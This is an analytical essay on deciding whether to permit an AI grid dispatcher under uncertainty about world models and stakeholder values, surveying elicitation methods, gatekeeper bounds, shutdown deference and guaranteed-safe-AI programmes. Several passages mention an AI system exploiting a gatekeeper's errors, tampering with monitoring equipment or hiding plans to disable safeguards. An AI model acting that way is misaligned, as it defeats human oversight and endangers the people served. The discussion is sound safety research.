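Doubt about which world model is right differs from the chance of a blackout within each model. Kutej and Rass call the first epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and the second aleatory uncertainty, which would remain even with complete information. They object that many risk assessments reduce everything to a single probability. For a one-year decision with known utilities, a single probability is enough, because the expected utility depends only on the average probability, 0.0024. The distinction matters once the operator can learn from experience and withdraw the system.

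### Four ways to finish

The operator can average the scores, weighting the four pairs by 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Allowing the system is then worth about −0.32, so the operator should refuse it.

It can also judge each option by its worst score. Allowing the system scores −9.01 at worst, so the operator should again refuse. Like maximin, this rule ignores probabilities, so the decision depends heavily on how unlikely a model must be before the analyst leaves it off the list.

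Minimising the largest regret also leads the operator to refuse the system. Allowing it could turn out 9.01 worse than refusing, while refusing could turn out at most 0.95 worse than allowing.

Finally, the operator can require a minimum probability that allowing the system is acceptable, meaning better than refusing it. Here the acceptable pairs have a combined weight of 80%, so the system passes if the requirement is 75% and fails if it is 95%. This rule does not account for how bad the unacceptable pairs are. If the second world model put the chance of a blackout at 50% instead of 1%, the probability would still be 80%. The rule also has to specify the order of the calculation, because the order can change the result. If the analyst first averages over the world models, allowing the system is worth 0.76 when a blackout is a loss of 100 and −1.40 when it is a loss of 1,000, so the probability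 that it is acceptable falls to 50%.

### Why doubt about values needs a common scale

The analyst could just as well have set the cost of a blackout at 1, which makes the benefit of a working system either 0.01 or 0.001. Each utility function still represents exactly the same preferences. But two of the four rules now give a different answer:

| Rule | Benefit fixed at 1 | Blackout fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
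| Average | −0.32, so refuse | +0.003, so allow |
| Worst case | −9.01, so refuse | −0.009, so refuse |
| Largest regret | 9.01 if allowed, 0.95 if refused, so refuse | 0.0090 if allowed, 0.0095 if refused, so allow |
| Probability of being acceptable | 80% | 80% |

To get from the first scale to the second, the analyst divides the milder utility function by 100 and the harsher one by 1,000, so the milder function counts ten times as much relative to the harsher one as it did before. This has the same effect on the average as keeping the original scale and raising the probability of the milder function from 1/2 to 10/11. Boutilier warned in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (2003) that decisions based on averaging over utility functions are sensitive in this way to how someone writes the functions down.

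An analyst who is unsure which of two utility functions is correct needs an exchange rate between them as well as their probabilities, just as an operator needs one to add up different people's utilities. Uncertainty about facts does not require an exchange rate, because a probability of 0.01 means the same thing in every world model and a single utility function values the outcomes in all of them.

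One proposal is to give the best and worst outcomes the same values under every utility function. If a blackout has a value of 0 and a working system has a value of 1, "not deployed" has a value of 0.9901 under one function and 0.9990 under the other, for an average of 0.9945. Allowing the system has a higher value, 0.9976, so the operator should allow it. This is the same as comparing the average risk with the average of the two threshold probabilities. The method is convenient, but it assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally under both functions. A stakeholder who is unsure how bad a blackout would be is unsure how much that gap matters.

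*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that an agent choosing between two actions needs to know only how good each action's result is, not the utility of every possible world. If the analyst therefore rescales each utility function to run from 0 to 1 over the available options, the milder function gives 1 to allowing and 0 to refusing, while the harsher one does the reverse, so the two options tie. With more than two options, adding a very bad one could also change the scale and so the decision.

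When one person is unsure of her own preferences, a better approach is to fix the scale with an outcome whose value she doesn't doubt. A stakeholder may know what a lower bill is worth to her but have never lived through a long blackout. The analyst should then fix the benefit of the lower bill at 1, and averaging over her two possible utility functions implies that the operator should refuse the system. Another stakeholder may remember a blackout vividly but doubt that lower bills will make much difference to her life. For her, the analyst should fix the value of the blackout, and the average implies that the operator should allow the system. An interviewer can ask a stakeholder which outcome she is surer about. When the two utility functions belong to different people, this question can't settle the scale, and the operator has to compare their interests directly.

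### Asking until the regret is small

The operator can also avoid assigning probabilities to utility functions. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) record only a lower and an upper limit for each utility. An option's regret is the most that another option could beat it by, under any utility function within those limits. The software recommends the option with the smallest regret and asks more questions if that regret is too large.

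On a scale where a blackout is 0 and a working system is 1, the value of "not deployed" lies between 0.9901 and 0.9990. Allowing the system is worth 0.9976 at the average risk, so allowing it could be a mistake of at most 0.0014, and refusing it a mistake of at most 0.0075. The software recommends allowing it. If a regret of 0.0014 is too large, an interviewer asks another question, in the form of a standard gamble.

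Asking the stakeholder whether she would accept a 0.24% chance of a blackout to get a working system settles the decision either way. Asking about 0.55%, the middle of the range, might not. If she would accept that chance, allowing the system is certainly right, but if she wouldn't, the possible mistake of 0.0014 remains. The most useful question depends on the estimated risk, so the engineers should finish their estimate before the interviews begin.

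Boutilier and colleagues found that when there are many outcomes, asking only about utilities that affect the current recommendation or its strongest alternative helps. In a simulated car rental problem with 150 unknown utilities, 80 such questions cut the regret from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2%. Always asking about the utility with the widest range did much worse, because many of the questions concerned cars that nobody could rent. In a simulated house purchase, the better strategy cut the regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

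The simulated customers answered every question accurately and knew exactly what they would get. Real respondents contradict themselves, and a single wrong answer can put a person's true utility outside the recorded limits. The calculated regret then no longer guarantees anything.

Boutilier and colleagues prefer minimax regret to averaging because people find it easier to state limits than to assign probabilities to entire utility functions. They also note that a choice which is nearly best on average may be far from the best for a particular person. Business customers using software to choose suppliers had complained about this, and wanted a guarantee about how much money they might be missing. Critics consider minimax regret too cautious, and an option nobody chooses can still change the decision. Excessive caution becomes less of a concern as questions reduce the regret, because at zero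 the recommended option is best under every remaining utility function. *RIGA* (2023) likewise stops asking questions once regret falls to a tolerance, which the analyst can set to zero. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) extends the approach to systems that act repeatedly, which is closer to what a dispatcher does.

### Planning for the least favourable preferences

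Preference-robust optimisation also starts from a set of possible utility functions, but judges each option by the function least favourable to it. For the grid, this is the function in which a blackout lowers utility by 1,000. Allowing the system is then worth −1.40 at the average risk, so the operator should refuse. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) notes that the set can represent one person's unclear preferences or several stakeholders who cannot agree.

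The method is more useful when there are too many outcomes to ask about each one. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, consider every utility function that fits a person's choices between lotteries and a general description of her attitudes, such as aversion to risk. Suppose a stakeholder's loss is 20 for a one-hour outage and 260 for a nine-hour one, and she dislikes gambling on the length of outages. She then prefers a certain five-hour outage to a coin toss between one hour and nine, so her loss from five hours is at most 140, the average of the other two losses. It is also at least 100, because each extra hour must be at least as bad as the first. A cautious operator would plan with 140, without needing to ask her about five-hour outages.

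Armbruster and Delage also use certainty equivalents. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure result that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. It has a natural unit, but the problem of scale remains because someone has to choose that unit. Measuring each option's value in dollars off the bill holds the value of the benefit fixed, while measuring it in minutes without power holds the value of the harm fixed. In the power grid example, those two scales led to opposite averages.

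### When a stakeholder cannot compare

All these methods assume that the stakeholder has definite utilities, even if nobody knows them yet. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) distinguishes this case from incomplete preferences, where she cannot compare the options herself. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) divides incomplete preferences into indecisiveness in beliefs, represented by several probability distributions, and indecisiveness in tastes, represented by several utility functions.

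An interviewer can test whether a stakeholder's preferences are incomplete by slightly improving one option. If she is indifferent between cheaper power and protection for a remote village, adding a dollar a year to the savings should make her prefer cheaper power. If she still can't choose, she probably finds the two incomparable. In that case, more questions won't narrow the range, and the analyst should not treat the range as measurement error.

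An option is then clearly wrong only if another is better under all of her utility functions. If the costs of 100 and 1,000 both express her tastes, neither allowing nor refusing the system is wrong by her standards, and someone with the authority to decide has to choose. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin's *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* deals with both kinds of gap by combining a set of probability distributions with partial information about how a person ranks the alternatives and how strong her preferences are. One of its approaches ranks options by their ranges of expected values. On the grid, the expected value of allowing the system ranges from −9.01 to 0.95, so any ranking depends on how much weight the chosen criterion gives to each end.

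*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) connects these gaps to human control of AI. In its model, an AI assistant can act, do nothing or defer to a human, who may let it proceed or switch it off. The paper proves that the assistant always stays under supervision if the human is fully rational. If the human sometimes errs, the assistant stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about her utilities.

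In the grid example, suppose the benefit is fixed at 1 and the system can defer to an official who knows the right utilities but makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. If the system assigns a blackout a utility of −100 with certainty, acting is worth 0.76 and deferring 0.68, so it acts alone. If it assigns equal probability to −100 and −1,000, acting is worth −0.32, refusing 0 and deferring 0.27, so it defers. In this second case, the error rate at which deferring stops being the best choice also depends on the scale. It is about 35% with the benefit fixed at 1, but about 16% with the harm of a blackout fixed at 1.

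Benavoli and colleagues also show that someone forced to choose between options she finds incomparable will look irrational. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and an assistant that assumes her preferences are complete will treat this as error and have less reason to defer to her. Developers create this problem when they train language models on forced choices between two answers. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would reduce it.

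Their last proposal concerns instructions to shut down. If a system's utility for obeying is a finite number, a valuable enough task can outweigh it. They therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so the system compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of task performance can make up for one act of disobedience. These preferences violate the continuity axiom, as does a literal refusal to trade reliability for money.

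Lexical priority works better for obeying shutdown commands than for preventing blackouts, because a system largely controls whether it obeys, while every way of running a grid carries some risk of a blackout. Even for shutdown, the priority should apply to the decision to obey, not to the chance that the shutdown succeeds. Otherwise, a dispatcher might spend without limit on backup switches to make success slightly more likely.

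### A cautious bound on harm

Averaging over theories about the world has a weakness that better utilities can't fix. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a set of theories that all fit the data. One is right, but nobody knows which. If most of the others predict less harm, the average may hide the danger that the right theory predicts. The highest estimate from any theory is a safe upper limit, but usually at least one theory predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest estimate among the theories that remain credible.

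The gatekeeper starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, it can multiply each theory's current probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, and use the theory with the largest product. On the grid, the products are 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0004 and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so the gatekeeper would use the second theory's risk of 0.01. After enough data, the chosen theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and a grid where demand, weather and software keep changing doesn't produce independent draws.

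A second theorem does not assume independence. The gatekeeper ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If *α* is less than *δ* times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory is kept at all times. The highest risk under any of the kept theories is then an upper limit on the true risk.

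The proof uses 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. This quantity never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/*δ* is at most *δ*. Likewise, a share with no expected profit has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its price. The probability of the true theory is therefore unlikely ever to fall below *δ* times its starting value, and this threshold is above *α*.

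Such a guarantee requires a lot of evidence when harm is rare. To have 95% confidence even if the theory with a prior of 0.2 is true, the operator needs an *α* just below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The operator can then drop the pessimistic theory only when that theory's probability falls below about 1%. If the only evidence is whether a blackout occurs each year, this takes about 336 years without a blackout. Until then the operator has to assume a risk of 0.01, which is above both stakeholder thresholds, 0.0099 and 0.001, so it would refuse the system under either utility function. Evidence from near misses or similar grids would shorten the wait.

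The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is on the original list with a prior above zero. If the AI system can fail in a way that no listed theory describes, the data will favour whichever theories come closest, and all of these may understate the risk. The gatekeeper must also calculate the probabilities accurately. Bengio and colleagues note that in practice a neural network would estimate them, and that the AI system proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

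They tested the method on a simulated agent choosing among ten actions for up to 25 steps. The agent earned rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. With a low *α*, the gatekeeper rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With an *α* near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a gatekeeper that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

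Even a gatekeeper given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is about 93%. A grid operator that approves a schedule every hour would need a limit of roughly one in nine million per schedule to keep the yearly risk at one in 1,000.

Bengio and colleagues treat doubt about what counts as harm as part of each theory. This avoids the problem of scale only because harm is yes-or-no in their framework, so the theories can't differ on its severity. Data may not settle the doubt. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the monitoring equipment records it. As long as the equipment works, both fit the data equally well, however much there is. A low enough *α* keeps both on the list. If tampering with the equipment is harm under the first theory, the gatekeeper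 can then block the first attempt.

### Sampling both kinds of doubt

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes simulating uncertainty about the world and about values together. Each simulated future draws a world from one distribution and a set of values from another, then follows a policy through that world. The software estimates the policy's expected utility, its chance of breaking a stated constraint, and its average loss in the worst 5% of futures. Institutions set limits on the last two, and the software picks the policy with the highest expected utility among those within both limits.

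The numerical test varies only the world. Conditions start out normal, and at each of 20 steps there is a 2% chance that they turn bad for good. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 per step in normal conditions and a conservative one earns 1. Both lose 2 per step in bad conditions, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when conditions first turn bad. A policy breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower. Duffey ran 200,000 simulations of each:

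| | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 8.75 | 8.87 |
| Chance of breaking the constraint | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% | 47.4 | 37.6 |

Duffey rejects the aggressive policy as too risky, but the conservative policy also has the higher expected utility, so the limits make no difference to the choice. He later describes, without giving numbers, a case where the limits reverse the choice. In that case, acting alone has the higher expected utility, but only a policy of referring uncertain cases to a human is within the limits.

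A small change to his example produces such a reversal. If the extra loss is 9 instead of 10, the expected utilities become about 9.13 for the aggressive policy and 8.86 for the conservative one, and the aggressive policy breaks the constraint 5.9% of the time. With a 5% limit, the software would now choose the conservative policy, even though its expected utility is lower.

Whether the limit is an improvement depends on where the utilities came from. If stakeholders stated them through gambles, the utilities already reflect how bad a total of −40 is, and the limit overrides the stakeholders' own answers. If the utilities are an analyst's rough guess, the limit is a sensible safeguard against getting the severity wrong. The results are also very sensitive to the exact limit. The conservative policy breaks the limit only when conditions turn bad at the first step, and the total is then exactly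 −40, so it would never break a limit of −41.

Sampling utility functions as well would bring back the problem of scale. Their average depends on the units of each function, and a total of −40 may be a disaster under one function and a nuisance under another. Limiting the probability of a physical event, such as a blackout lasting over an hour, avoids this problem because the event is defined the same way under every utility function.

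### Whether an entropy term can represent doubt

Walters and colleagues present Cumulative Risk Exposure as accounting for uncertainty in both the world model and the preference model. The expected loss can do this if someone averages it over the candidate world models and preference models and chooses a scale for the losses. The entropic term can't replace that calculation for either kind of uncertainty.

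If the term measures how spread out the predicted outcomes are, it depends only on the average chance of a blackout, so it is the same whether engineers know that the chance is 0.0024 or are unsure whether it is 0.0005 or 0.01. If it measures expected information gain, it responds to the engineers' doubt, but a year of operation would provide only about 0.002 nats of information about which world model is right. With *β* and the benefit both at 1, that would change the score by two-thousandths of the benefit. The term is small because a year without a blackout is weak evidence. If the operator could learn nothing, the term would be zero, although doubt that nobody can resolve is at least as good a reason for caution as doubt that can be resolved.

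Neither version responds to doubt about values, because the predicted outcomes are the same whether stakeholders assign a blackout a loss of 100 or 1,000. Walters and colleagues suggest that *β* could partly reflect confidence in the stated preferences, though they note that someone fully confident in them might still want an entropic term. But lowering *β* makes every loss count for less against that term, so a stakeholder unsure whether a blackout is terrible or catastrophic would get less protection from blackouts.

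Averaging the preference distributions themselves has a similar effect. With *β* at 0.1, a blackout is so improbable under the harsher distribution that it adds almost nothing to the average. Under the combined distribution, a blackout is about 107 times as bad as a working system is good, which is much closer to the milder figure of 100 than to the average of 550. The permitted risk would be about 0.009, and the operator would allow the system.

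## Deciding whether a detailed world model is worth building

A detailed world model is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of a blackout under AI dispatch is 0.0005 on one theory (80% probable) and 0.01 on the other (20% probable). Suppose a working system saves £10 million a year and stakeholders consider a blackout 1,000 times as bad as that saving is good. The average risk is 0.0024, above the break-even risk of 0.001, so the operator refuses the system. With a perfect model, the operator would know which theory is right. If the first is right, the operator could allow the system and gain about £5 million a year after allowing for the remaining risk. Because that theory is 80% probable, the model is worth up to about £4 million a year.

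If stakeholders consider a blackout only 100 times as bad, the operator allows the system anyway. A perfect model would change that decision only if the second theory was right, and allowing the system would then be just £100,000 a year worse than refusing it. There is a 20% chance of that, so the model is worth about £20,000 a year. Decision theorists call these amounts the expected value of perfect information. Real models leave some doubt, so they are worth less. The amount depends heavily on stakeholders' utilities, so it makes sense to interview them before commissioning a simulator.

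### Three programmes that rely on models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. If a full proof is out of reach, the verifier may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. For AI dispatch, the specification might be that the chance of a regional blackout is at most 0.001 per year, and the model would cover power flows, weather and equipment failures.

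They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if people managed to build it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models that people can test against human-made ones |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
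| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 suits rules about the system's own outputs. For example, a proof that a dispatcher never tells a power station to exceed its rated output doesn't depend on the weather. The paper also says that a model need not be complete and that the right amount of detail depends on the specification. That requirement is more modest than the "arbitrarily complex world models" that Walters and colleagues contrast with their own approach.

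*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that predicts events without pursuing goals. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions, both with explicit uncertainty. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI system's proposed action causes harm, and people would choose how much risk to tolerate.

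Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the central component, the Predictor. Its training data separate facts from claims. If a minister has said that the grid is safe, the data record that the minister said so, and the Predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it should have no incentive to steer events. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most

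*C* × *R*.

Among Predictors with random initial settings, *R* is the largest share that is dangerous at any level of training error. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability of training a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but an official would want measurements.

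The theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated false predictions, such as a hidden plan to disable safeguards. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and a single mistaken forecast during a heat wave might black out a region. The guardrail limits how much an answer can raise the log-odds of harm compared with giving no answer. Doubling a one-in-a-million risk and doubling a one-in-1,000 risk both raise the log-odds by about 0.69, but the second adds 1,000 times as much expected loss, so no single limit can match stakeholders' losses at every level of background risk.

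The third programme, Safeguarded AI, which ARIA is funding with £59 million, set out to build gatekeepers with mathematical guarantees. It also depends on stakeholders' preferences, so an elaborate world model doesn't remove the need to ask people what they want. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wants groups of stakeholders to deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications, and asks for ways to combine their preferences when information about them is incomplete. ARIA has funded six teams to connect the technical work with societal values and governance.

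### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

Safeguarded AI has moved away from power grids. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised machine-learning capabilities. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' models had repeatedly improved more than he predicted, so he expected many of these capabilities to arrive without a dedicated team. The money went to software tools for modelling and proof.

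ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also dropped the planned second phase of its applications in physical systems, although existing projects will run to completion. The agency is instead spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. Energy networks were among the examples in ARIA's original call for applications, and Ammann still lists energy dispatch as a possible application.

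These reasons don't show that a verified model of a power grid is impossible, but operators don't yet have one to copy. Software is an easier place to begin because the code determines most of what can happen. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which formally verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

Scientist AI is at an earlier stage. The research page of LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing it, lists theoretical papers and an experiment on existing language models, but no results from a trained Predictor. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. The method for separating facts from claims has a set of requirements but no finished algorithm yet.

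### What a clean record proves

Without a detailed model, an operator can run the system and count failures. If the chance of harm in each independent trial is *p*, the chance of no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A limit of 0.001 therefore requires about 3,000 trials without harm, or about 4,700 in total if one trial ends in harm.

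Dividing time more finely doesn't shorten the wait. Showing that a system meets a yearly limit of 0.001 takes 3,000 years without a failure. Counting days instead gives 365 times as many trials, but the limit per trial becomes 365 times as strict. Running the system in 100 similar districts would cut the wait to 30 years, but only if failures in different districts were independent.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" means about 63% confidence here, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, one can conclude only that the rate is below three failures per million miles.

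Trials are a poor way to check for a harm that must never happen. No finite record can show that the risk is zero, and the trials themselves may cause the harm. If the risk is 0.001 per trial, there is a 95% chance that the harm will occur at least once in 3,000 trials. The operator can make the trials safer by having staff review the AI system's schedules without carrying them out, but it then needs an argument that the system would perform equally well when in control.

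Near misses provide evidence sooner. Suppose one in 100 serious voltage disturbances leads to a blackout. A yearly blackout limit of 0.001 then permits 0.1 disturbances a year, which takes 30 years without a disturbance to establish, instead of 3,000 years without a blackout. Redundancy can also reduce the evidence needed. If a blackout requires two independent safeguards to fail in the same trial, each can fail in up to about 3.2% of trials and still meet a limit of 0.001 per trial. About 95 trials of each safeguard without a failure would support that 3.2% limit. But if both safeguards rely on a weather forecast that fails in one trial in 200, and either fails whenever the forecast does, the combined risk can't be below 0.005. Both methods depend on a small world model that someone has to check.

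Old trials become less relevant when conditions change. If a vendor updates the dispatcher every month, no version accumulates more than about 30 daily trials, so the upper limit stays near 10% per day. The operator can count trials of earlier versions only if it has reason to believe that the updates didn't affect safety. People may also change their behavior in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive as they get used to self-driving cars, which would make earlier test results less reliable.

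### How accurate a model has to be

A model can estimate the chance of a rare combination of events from plentiful data about parts of the system. Every hour of running a grid provides data on demand, power flows and forecast errors, even if the last blackout was decades ago. But any guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. In Dalrymple and colleagues' simplest case, the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, so a plan with a proof of safety over *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. For hourly schedules, *ε* could be no more than about one in nine million, the same limit as for the risk per schedule, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a whole grid.

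Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, study a more ambitious goal. They imagine an AI system making public decisions, such as setting tax rates, and measure success by citizens' combined utilities. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, with high probability, its expected future welfare is within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable. They prove that such a policy exists if, for every situation and action, the KL divergence of the model's predictions from the true probabilities is below

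*ε*² × (1 − *γ*)⁴ / (8*W*²).

Here *ε* is the tolerance, *γ* the discount factor per step, and *W* the difference between the highest and lowest possible discounted welfare. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of one tenth of *W*, the divergence must be below one eight-millionth. If an event has a true probability of 50%, the model's estimate must be within about 0.025 percentage points. If the true probability is 0.001, the estimate must be within about 1.6% of that figure. Estimating a frequency that precisely would take about four million trials. Raising the discount factor to 0.99, so that the planner looks about ten times as far ahead, makes the limit on the divergence 10,000 times stricter.

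This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a cruder model may work well without the guarantee. Berdoz and Wattenhofer themselves doubt that such policies could be a primary tool for public decisions. They also propose a weaker guarantee, under which a filter only has to keep society out of states from which even the best policy couldn't achieve a minimum level of welfare. The filter permits an action if its estimated value exceeds a bar, which rises with the model's error. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the required minimum is 5 out of a possible 10. Ignoring simulation error, the bar is as follows:

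| KL divergence of the model | Equivalent error for a 50% event | Bar an action must clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7 percentage points | 6.9 |
| 0.001 | 2.2 percentage points | 9.97 |
| 0.01 | 7 percentage points | 19.6 |

No action can be worth more than 10, so an error of 7 points makes the filter block all of them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a poor model can stop the safe policy from acting. In a power grid, someone else would then have to take over dispatch, which carries its own risks. Berdoz and Wattenhofer also note that measuring a model's accuracy exactly would require knowing the true probabilities, so in practice people would have to use a cautious estimate.

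### The costs of using one

Building a model takes a lot of expert time. One ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain as part of its work to model the industry and find uses for AI. Grid engineers can start from well-understood equations for power flows, but they still have to describe how traders, customers and the AI dispatcher behave.

Running the model costs money too, and it may not improve safety. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails in which a language model predicts the consequences of an AI agent's next action and sends risky actions back for revision. In digital office tasks, the guardrails raised the safety scores of all four agents, for example from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100 for Qwen3.5-27B. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash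 completed safely rose from 20% to 33%, but the other three agents did slightly or substantially worse. With the guardrails, the models processed about six times as much text in the office tasks and three times as much in the household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also found that several models missed many more risks when predicting beyond the next action, even when their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Most actions are harmless, so a predictor can be accurate while missing most of the dangerous ones. For example, a forecaster who predicted "no blackout" for a power grid every day would almost always be right but would miss every blackout.

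When Qwen's guardrail then received inverted predictions, its task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7 and its safety score rose to 90.1, presumably because an agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule. A better safety score after adding a world model therefore doesn't show that the model's predictions are accurate. An operator should also test a guardrail that blocks just as many actions without using the predictions.

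Detailed models are also hard for stakeholders to check. A hospital director can dispute the claim that a blackout is 999 times as bad as a working system is good, but she can't review a simulator of every power line and generator. Better AI may not solve this. Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people still have to understand.

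### Whether an accurate model is possible

Critics doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough for proofs about AI to mean much. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs would need far more detailed models and measurements than people can obtain. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

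They offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex. The first is that a model can represent its own uncertainty. For example, it can list a range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do, and the verifier can check the system against the whole range. This avoids false precision, but if the range is wide enough, nothing passes, as with Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter.

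Their second reply is that the most worrying AI systems would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This argument has some force for AI systems that deliberately seize control, but it doesn't cover accidents, since an AI dispatcher can cause a blackout without understanding the grid at all.

The third reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This seems right and is a good reason to write assumptions down. But it doesn't show that the model has to be detailed, since "the two safeguards fail independently" is also an explicit assumption and is much easier to dispute than a detailed model.

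### Learning a model from recordings

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tried a middle course in a car-racing game. They recorded 600 drives, most of them careful and some deliberately unsafe, and trained a neural network on them to simulate the game. A person then drove in this simulator for about five minutes, getting into dangerous situations on purpose, and spent about 66 minutes answering questions about 500 pairs of clips from those drives. The safe clip received a preference of 1 if the other showed the car on the grass, but if both were safe, the better one received 0.75. The software learned a reward function from these answers and used it to choose among simulated plans for the car.

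During this training, the car never drove on the grass in the original game, while a car trained by a standard trial-and-error method spent about 50,000 steps there. The recorded drives included some unsafe driving, but people could choose when and how to do it. Once deployed, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, although it tended to score fewer points.

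A simulator trained on 25 drives still worked fairly well, but one trained on 10 did not. The method still worked when 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong, but the car drove badly when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both made performance much worse.

A grid operator could divide the work in the same way, using recordings to learn what happens and people's answers to learn what they want. It couldn't cause blackouts just to record them, so it would need data on near misses or an engineering simulator. The preference labels of 1 and 0.75 aren't utilities, because they don't measure how much worse a blackout is than an expensive day. The method also provides no guarantee. Each version of the car had ten test runs, and even ten runs without a failure would only put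 an upper limit of about 26% on the chance of failure.

### When simple rules do better

Simple rules sometimes predict better than detailed models. In *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2014), David Aikman and colleagues compared ways of predicting which large banks would fail in the global financial crisis. Bank regulators use risk-weighted capital ratios, which count risky assets more heavily than safe ones, often with weights from the banks' own models. The leverage ratio, which divides capital by total unweighted assets, was often a better predictor. Short decision trees performed about as well as statistical models that used more information.

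Investing provides similar evidence. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) found that none of 14 portfolio models consistently beat dividing money equally among the available assets. It estimated that with 25 assets, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to do better.

In both cases, the complex method had to estimate many quantities from limited data, and the errors outweighed the benefit of the extra detail. The same should hold for AI risk when disasters are rare, extreme events matter and conditions keep changing. It should also hold when someone can gain by manipulating the model, as a bank can by understating its risks or an AI dispatcher can by exploiting a gatekeeper's errors.

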